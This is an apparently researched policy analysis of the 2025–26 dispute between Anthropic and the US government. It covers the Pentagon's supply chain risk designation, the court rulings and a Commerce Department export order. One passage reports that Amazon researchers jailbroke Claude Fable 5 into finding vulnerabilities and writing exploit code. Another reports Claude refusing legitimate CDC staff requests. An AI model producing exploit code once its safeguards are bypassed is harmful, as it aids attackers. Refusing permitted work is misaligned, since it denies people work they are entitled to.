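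In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

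The Pentagon already had some power over Anthropic by Emerson's measure, since ordinary negotiation was enough to remove most of the limits. The timing also resembled hold-up, because the Pentagon demanded new terms after Anthropic had obtained its clearance and built Claude Gov, neither of which is worth much to private customers. But these investments were probably small compared with the cost of Claude itself, so the risk that Anthropic would lose them gave the Pentagon little leverage.

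On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government power over private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

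Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. They make more sense as bargaining, because either would give Anthropic more to lose by refusing. An ordinary customer could not make either threat.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

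A supply chain risk designation excludes a company's products from certain federal procurements on security grounds. Hegseth formalized Anthropic's designation on March 3, under two laws. By then the General Services Administration, the Treasury and several other agencies had begun removing Claude.

### What the contract was worth

If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, Anthropic would have received $100 million a year. According to a securities filing of November 2, 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

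| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
| Revenue at an annual rate | $5.6 billion | $68 billion |
| $100 million as a share of the annual rate | 1.8 percent | 0.15 percent |
| Time needed to earn $100 million | About a week | About half a day |

Even 1.8 percent is well below the 5 percent that put a contractor in the top tenth of Samuels's sample. Resource dependence theory implies that a company in this position is free to refuse an unwelcome term, and Anthropic did. But Google accepted the any-lawful-use clause with an even smaller share of its revenue at stake, so low dependence alone doesn't explain why Anthropic refused.

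The ban put far more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than the contract was worth. Anthropic told the court that if the full set of restrictions took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It also expected its 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars." Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most it could have earned from the Pentagon agreement in a year.

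Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, since it was asking a judge to stop the ban. The government pointed out that the company had kept growing but did not offer a lower figure. Lin gave the growth little weight because she had blocked the ban on March 26, less than a month after it began. Anthropic's growth since then shows that the announcement alone did not ruin the company, but not what several years of enforcement would have done.

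### Pressure through other customers

Most of the threatened revenue came from private companies that also sell to the government. Suppose an engineering company earns $500 million a year from the Pentagon and pays Anthropic $2 million a year for Claude, which its staff use mainly on commercial projects. If it has to choose between them, it will drop Claude and buy a rival model. If 1,000 such companies did the same, Anthropic would lose $2 billion a year. The Pentagon could apply this pressure without buying anything from Anthropic, as long as Anthropic's customers depended on the Pentagon more than on Claude.

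Lin called Hegseth's order to contractors a secondary boycott, a term for pressuring the companies that deal with the real target. In the weeks before she blocked the ban, many defense contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Anthropic. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA is a civilian agency, so Trump's order to all agencies probably mattered more in that case than Hegseth's order to contractors.

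The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. But the order could work without legal force. As Lin noted, the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, which Pfeffer and Salancik would call discretion. It could use that freedom to punish a company that kept using Claude by quietly giving it no more work.

In court, the Justice Department described a much narrower ban, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an article on the law firm Wiley's website. The department said contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. They could also use it under a general license to write software for a military system, as long as Anthropic was not formally a subcontractor. An aircraft maker that had heard this explanation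 would have had little reason to stop using Claude in its airliner division. But in the first days after February 27, it would have had only Hegseth's post to rely on, and several law firms were warning that the government's actions might have broad effects.

This kind of pressure works best when customers can easily switch to another product, as they can with AI models. But it also hurts the contractors, which lose a tool they chose and may have to rebuild products that rely on it. Trade associations representing government contractors told the court that members had already seen contracts end and partnerships freeze. Contractors will probably pass some of that cost on to the Pentagon through higher prices later.

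Emerson's rule still fits, but only if Anthropic's dependence on the government includes revenue from other customers. Counting that revenue is reasonable here because Hegseth had made this threat before Anthropic refused. It would be less reasonable to count every private customer that might one day want a federal contract, since almost any company would then count as dependent on the state.

### What the government needed from Anthropic

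Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a security risk and, the same day, that it would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days. The Pentagon evidently couldn't replace Claude overnight, but officials apparently expected to manage without it by September, which rival labs' agreements soon made easier.

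Negotiations also continued. On March 2, Michael wrote the memo justifying the designation, in which he described Anthropic as a "hostile party" and an unacceptable threat. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language, commenting, "I think we are very close here." Lin saw this as evidence that the security concern was a pretext. Michael may have hoped the designation would persuade Anthropic to sign, but that would also suggest he was using it as a bargaining tool.

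A new product then gave officials another reason to deal with the company. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials on Mythos, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the court file, the White House budget office was preparing for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

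One way to restore balance, according to Emerson, is to make the stronger party value the relationship more. About seven weeks after Trump posted that the government didn't need or want Anthropic's technology, parts of the government wanted it. But the Pentagon kept defending the designation in court. Different officials wanted different things from Anthropic, a division that Rogerson also describes in weapons buying, so the company could gain support in one part of the government without gaining any from Hegseth.

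### The government's case

A military buyer has good reasons not to rely on a supplier that keeps the right to restrict lawful uses. Suppose a warship's crew wants AI to aim and fire at attacking speedboats because people might react too slowly. The law may allow this, but it could count as lethal autonomous warfare under Anthropic's policy. The navy would not want to discover during an attack that Anthropic interprets that phrase differently.

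Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that takes on essential work and then "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology."

The government also cited specific incidents. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. In a later conversation with one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. Still, an officer who heard about the conversation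 could reasonably have worried about the next operation.

Claude had also refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They were using the ordinary commercial version instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident shows that limits a lab builds into a model can get in the way of legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence of bad faith.

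Michael's memo made the more serious claim that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government dropped this argument after the company explained that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic also can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing its red lines, which were only contract terms. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it, and that many other suppliers could tamper with an update too.

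The argument about reliability justifies some of what the government did. If the military can't count on Claude, it has reason to keep Claude out of its own systems and the products contractors build for it. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But the argument doesn't justify stopping a contractor's payroll office from using Claude, or removing it from the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

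### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws, each with its own route to a judge.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
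| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, September 25, by two votes to one |

In California, Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the law as Congress's response to covert acts such as planting malicious code, which would not include a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. If officials could use the law against any company they found too difficult to trust, its limits would have no effect.

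Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to explain to Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his letters didn't discuss any. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

Her ruling also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Courts usually give the government more freedom when it is managing its own contracts. Lin refused to apply that standard because a government-wide ban and a secondary boycott were acts of "sovereign power, not contractual power." The Pentagon's power as a customer ended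 with the contract, and most of the damage Anthropic feared came from the government's powers as a state.

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

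In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The disagreement over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority found no due process violation because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then let it contest them.

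The wording of the two laws helps to explain the different results. One refers to an "adversary" and the other to a "person". An American company with a top secret clearance is certainly a person, but it is hard to call it an adversary. "Manipulate" also covers limits that a supplier builds in openly more easily than "subvert" does. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats.

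Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the law did not authorize the action against Anthropic and therefore did not consider the First Amendment claim, according to Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary, has her arguing that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That would support the majority, so it is probably a slip.)

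The courts disagreed about the First Amendment, and the wording of the laws can't explain why. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had called for limits on military AI for years, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. Lin observed that Anthropic's restrictions were as old as its advocacy, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei defended the restrictions in public.

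Amodei refused the clause and criticized the government's position in the same statement, so the timing can't show which provoked the response. Michael's memo favors Lin's explanation, because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. OpenAI signed, publicly opposed Anthropic's designation and kept its contract, which slightly favors the majority's explanation. Amodei gave another explanation in a staff memo that the press obtained in March. He thought Anthropic was out of favor partly because it had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation.

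In the majority's view, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term. If Lin is right, the Pentagon also wanted Anthropic's silence, which has nothing to do with how well Claude works. That would be closer to the demand in Salancik's study, where the government used missile contracts to change whom companies hired.

If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it can't order contractors to end their other business with Anthropic. Civilian agencies could buy Claude or choose something else for lawful reasons. This would remove much of the pressure on Anthropic that comes through its other customers, though a cautious contractor might still avoid a company that the Pentagon dislikes.

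On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360 reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials supported the request. The technology trade group CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors were now less certain about what could make them a supply chain risk.

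As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. Since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch in three major cases.

### Checking the conditions for compliance

The table applies Pfeffer and Salancik's ten conditions to Anthropic's situation on February 26, the day it refused, to check whether their theory would have predicted the refusal. Anthropic knew about the threats by then, but the government had not yet acted on them.

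| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier knows what the customer wants | Yes | The two sides had exchanged drafts, and Hegseth had set a deadline |
| It receives something from the customer | Yes | It had an agreement worth up to $200 million |
| The resource is critical or a large part of its operations | No for the contract, perhaps for the threatened revenue | The contract was worth at most 1.8 percent of revenue, but the ban threatened billions |
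| The customer controls the resource, and there is no other source | Partly | Only the government could offer military work, but private demand was growing quickly |
| The supplier controls nothing the customer needs | No | The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude |
| The customer can observe compliance | Partly | It could see a signature but not what a future model might do |
| Compliance would not clash with others' demands | Unclear | Anthropic mainly cited its own purpose and Claude's limits |
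| The supplier has no control over the demand | Mostly | It could negotiate the wording, but Hegseth insisted on all lawful uses |
| The supplier is able to comply | Yes | The limits were contract terms, so signing required no change to Claude |
| The supplier wants to survive | Yes | But losing the contract would not have threatened its survival |

If we consider only the contract, the theory gives little reason to expect Anthropic to comply, because the revenue was small and the Pentagon needed Claude for at least a few months. Google gave in with even less revenue at stake, but by April the Pentagon could more easily do without Google. Both cases fit the theory fairly well, although several of the marks in the table are debatable, and such marks are easier to assign in hindsight.

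The difficulty of observing compliance may have made Anthropic less willing to sign. The government told Lin's court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin concluded from this that signing alone would not have spared Anthropic punishment. If Anthropic's managers suspected this in February, they had less to gain from giving in.

The threat to Anthropic's sales to other customers is harder to fit into the theory. Before Anthropic refused, Hegseth had told it that he would cut it off from companies affiliated with the Pentagon. If Anthropic believed that this could cost it billions of dollars, the theory should have predicted that it would be more willing to compromise. Perhaps the company cared more about its two limits than about the money. It may also have expected a court to block the most damaging measures, as Lin did 27 days after Hegseth announced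 them.

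## Compute, export orders and political support: what the state controls besides revenue

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because it sold so little to the state. Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to its prospectus, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). But a government also has powers that don't depend on being a customer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its power over exports in a letter that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers for 18 days.

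### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was meant only for selected partners, to help them defend their own systems.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

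Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers in Paris lost Fable, and so did a design firm in Ohio with only American staff. Anthropic's older models stayed available, which probably preserved most of its revenue. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* put the company's annualized revenue shortly before the order at $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. If losing the two models cut revenue by only 5 percent, 18 days would have cost about $116 million, more than the Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year.

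The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Once jailbroken, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also gives Anthropic's account, that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws.

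Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a stake in this result because it wanted its product back, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and customers regained Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give officials early access to some future models, tell them about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research.

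In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order, noted that the letter set no criteria for doing so and provided no way to appeal.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for a particular export. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

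He cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

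It was also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable to check a contract receives an answer, but the model stays on a server. The Commerce Department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

The department could argue that foreign users might copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible case, because an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology.

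No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, permission to sell was critical to Anthropic, officials had very wide discretion over it, and no other government could grant it. Unlike an electric company, which has to serve its customers, the Commerce Department had no duty to let Anthropic sell.

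The government did not always need to issue an order. On June 26, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause four months earlier, but good relations with one department did not spare it this request. OpenAI may have agreed partly out of caution, but it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic.

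### Chips, land, power and political favors

For most other things the government controls, a lab has at least a partial alternative.

| Resource | Who decides | Officials' discretion | Another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licenses | Commerce Department | Wide | Data centers in the United States need no export license |
| Federal land | The agency that manages it | Wide | Private land |
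| Power and building permits | Mostly states, utilities and local governments | Varies by place | Another state, or generators on site |
| National laboratories' computers and data | Energy Department | Wide | Private computers, but not for classified data |
| White House backing | The president | Almost unlimited | Governors and foreign governments, in part |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Congress and the courts | Limited for the president alone | Lobbying in each state |

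Chip licenses matter most to labs that want to build data centers abroad. The data center that OpenAI and its partners announced for the United Arab Emirates in May 2025 needed American approval for its chips. Officials can also attach unusual conditions to a license. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses.

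In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to offer federal land for them. The Energy Department chose four sites, including one at Idaho National Laboratory. This can save developers time, but they can also build on private land, which is plentiful.

Electricity is harder to get, and much of the authority over it lies outside Washington. States regulate local utilities, and local officials may decide whether a data center can run its own generators. xAI, for example, applied to the county health department for a permit for gas turbines in Memphis. A president would find it hard to punish a lab by cutting off its electricity, although a slow federal review could delay a project that affects protected wetlands.

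The national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but an AI lab can rent far more capacity from cloud companies. The national laboratories' knowledge is harder to replace. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, on a classifier for detecting dangerous questions about nuclear technology. No private company could have offered the same classified expertise. Still, an AI lab can sell its models without that expertise, so losing access would barely reduce its revenue.

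White House support is harder to value. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion of private money in American data centers over four years. Trump offered to help the project get electricity, and his endorsement may have reassured investors and local officials. He could withdraw that support at any time without giving a reason. Governors who want the jobs can provide some of the same help, but they cannot order federal agencies to act faster.

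Some labs also want the federal government to override state AI laws so they face one set of rules. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in March 2025. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding. These steps may discourage states from passing new laws, but the president cannot set aside existing ones without Congress or a court.

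Anthropic opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws and later supported a California law on the safety of advanced AI. By Emerson's rule, the White House gains little power over a lab by offering something the lab does not want.

### Computing power from private companies

Labs buy most of their computing power, or compute, from private companies. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About half of this falls before the end of 2030. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the October commitments at roughly $800 billion, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported $895.4 billion in early November.

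Of the total, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 alone. That is about 700 times the maximum annual payment under the Pentagon agreement, and slightly more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

These commitments make permission to sell even more important. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. The money is due only as the companies provide the capacity. If the government kept a lab's best models off the market for a year, the lab would still have to pay for computers it had rented to run them, and it couldn't hold out as long as a lab with smaller fixed costs.

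The government might also pressure a lab through these suppliers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell cloud computing to the Pentagon. Read literally, Hegseth's February order barring military contractors from doing business with Anthropic would have forced all three to choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest customers.

They would have had good reason to resist. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, and that this investment accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in a recent quarter. But Amazon also sells competing models, and its researchers' report led to the June order. Roytburg cites reports that Amazon took its findings to the White House, and others that it had told Anthropic first. Amazon's motives are unclear, but the episode shows that a supplier can affect a lab's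 relations with the government without cutting off its access to computers.

Anthropic rents a large data center tied to the operations of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. Officials would find SpaceX easier to pressure than Amazon. SpaceX told investors that good relations with American agencies are critical to its business, so if officials threatened its contracts, it would have more to lose than Amazon by refusing. It would also have less reason than Amazon to protect Anthropic, because it owns xAI, a competitor.

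### OpenAI and the federal backstop

OpenAI's commitments were larger, about $1.4 trillion over eight years by its own count in November 2025. On November 5 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might help finance OpenAI's chips with a "backstop." This guarantee would have the government repay lenders if OpenAI could not, so lenders could charge less interest. Friar wrote later that day that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

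Sacks, then still at the White House, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major companies developing frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

Sacks's argument fits the theory of mutual dependence, but Lockheed got its 1971 loan guarantee in large part because jobs were at stake. Congress might be more sympathetic than Sacks to a lab whose failure would stop construction in dozens of districts.

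In an October 27 letter to the White House, OpenAI had already proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. Altman also said the company had discussed loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States. The guarantees would help the factories' owners borrow, and OpenAI would benefit as a customer.

Federal credit has since reached the AI industry in a similar way. Later in November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. This kind of aid gives officials less control over a lab than guaranteeing the lab's own debts would, because the lab is not the borrower. Lockheed, whose debts the government had guaranteed, needed permission even to enter a new line of business.

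### Ordinary regulation or customer power?

The June order may look like ordinary regulation, because the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter to a lab that had never sold to a government. Similarly, a drug company needs approval to sell a new medicine even if no government hospital will buy it.

How the dispute ended supports this objection. Spencer Fane lists three commitments in Lutnick's final letter: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for model releases, and to report malicious activity. None concerned the any-lawful-use clause, and the Pentagon kept fighting Anthropic in court after Fable returned. OpenAI also had to limit a release, even though it had agreed to the terms the Pentagon wanted.

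There are also reasons for suspicion. The order applied to only one company, although weaker models from other labs could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Ten days earlier, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out, Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing of advanced models. Hegseth celebrated the export controls, writing that they proved the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

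Hegseth's post shows that he was pleased, but not that he influenced Lutnick, and an arbitrary decision is not necessarily retaliation for a lost contract. The objection is therefore mostly right about the June order. The order was a clear case of resource dependence, which can involve a regulator as easily as a customer, but there is little evidence that the government used it to get better terms as a buyer. Better evidence would be an official offering a license in return for a contract clause, or labs that signed the clause getting faster approvals than comparable labs that did not.

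The main difference from ordinary regulation was that officials had more discretion. A drug company knows in advance what kinds of trials it has to run, and it can challenge a rejection. Anthropic had no published standard to follow and could not know what would satisfy the department.

Discretion matters even more when the same government is also a buyer and a political ally. Suppose a lab would lose $100 million by refusing a contract term. Its managers also think that refusing would raise the chance of a later export order by 2 percentage points, and that such an order would cost $10 billion. The added risk is worth

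0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million

so it counts for twice as much as the contract. The managers might give in even if no official had mentioned exports or thought of using them.

The combination can also restrain the government. An administration that wants American labs to lead the world, and wants their models for its own cyber defenses, works against both goals when it takes one of those models off the market. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave officials a reason to settle quickly. The departments were also still divided over Anthropic. While the Pentagon was moving its work away from Claude, Lutnick was meeting with Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown to get Fable back on the market.

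### Courts, Congress, states and foreign customers

Courts can stop an unlawful order, but they may be too slow. Judge Lin blocked the government's ban on Anthropic 27 days after Hegseth announced it, while the Fable episode lasted only 18 days. The export control act also exempts decisions made under it from much of the usual court review. So a company generally has to argue that officials went beyond the law or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they acted unreasonably.

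Congress reacted faster. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether other models had the same capabilities, and whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) set a deadline of June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. The timing may be a coincidence, since he was already negotiating with Anthropic.

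Congress could also expand the department's power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. If it became law, a company in Anthropic's position would lose one of its best arguments.

US states can do little about an export order. They have more influence over permits and their own AI laws, which a lab has to obey even if it has the president's support.

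Foreign customers can buy from somebody else. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, wrote that the order angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. A bank in Frankfurt that lost Fable overnight has reason to keep another country's model ready, even if that model is somewhat worse. If customers switched, Anthropic would be hurt first, so the risk restrains officials only if they care about American labs' sales abroad.
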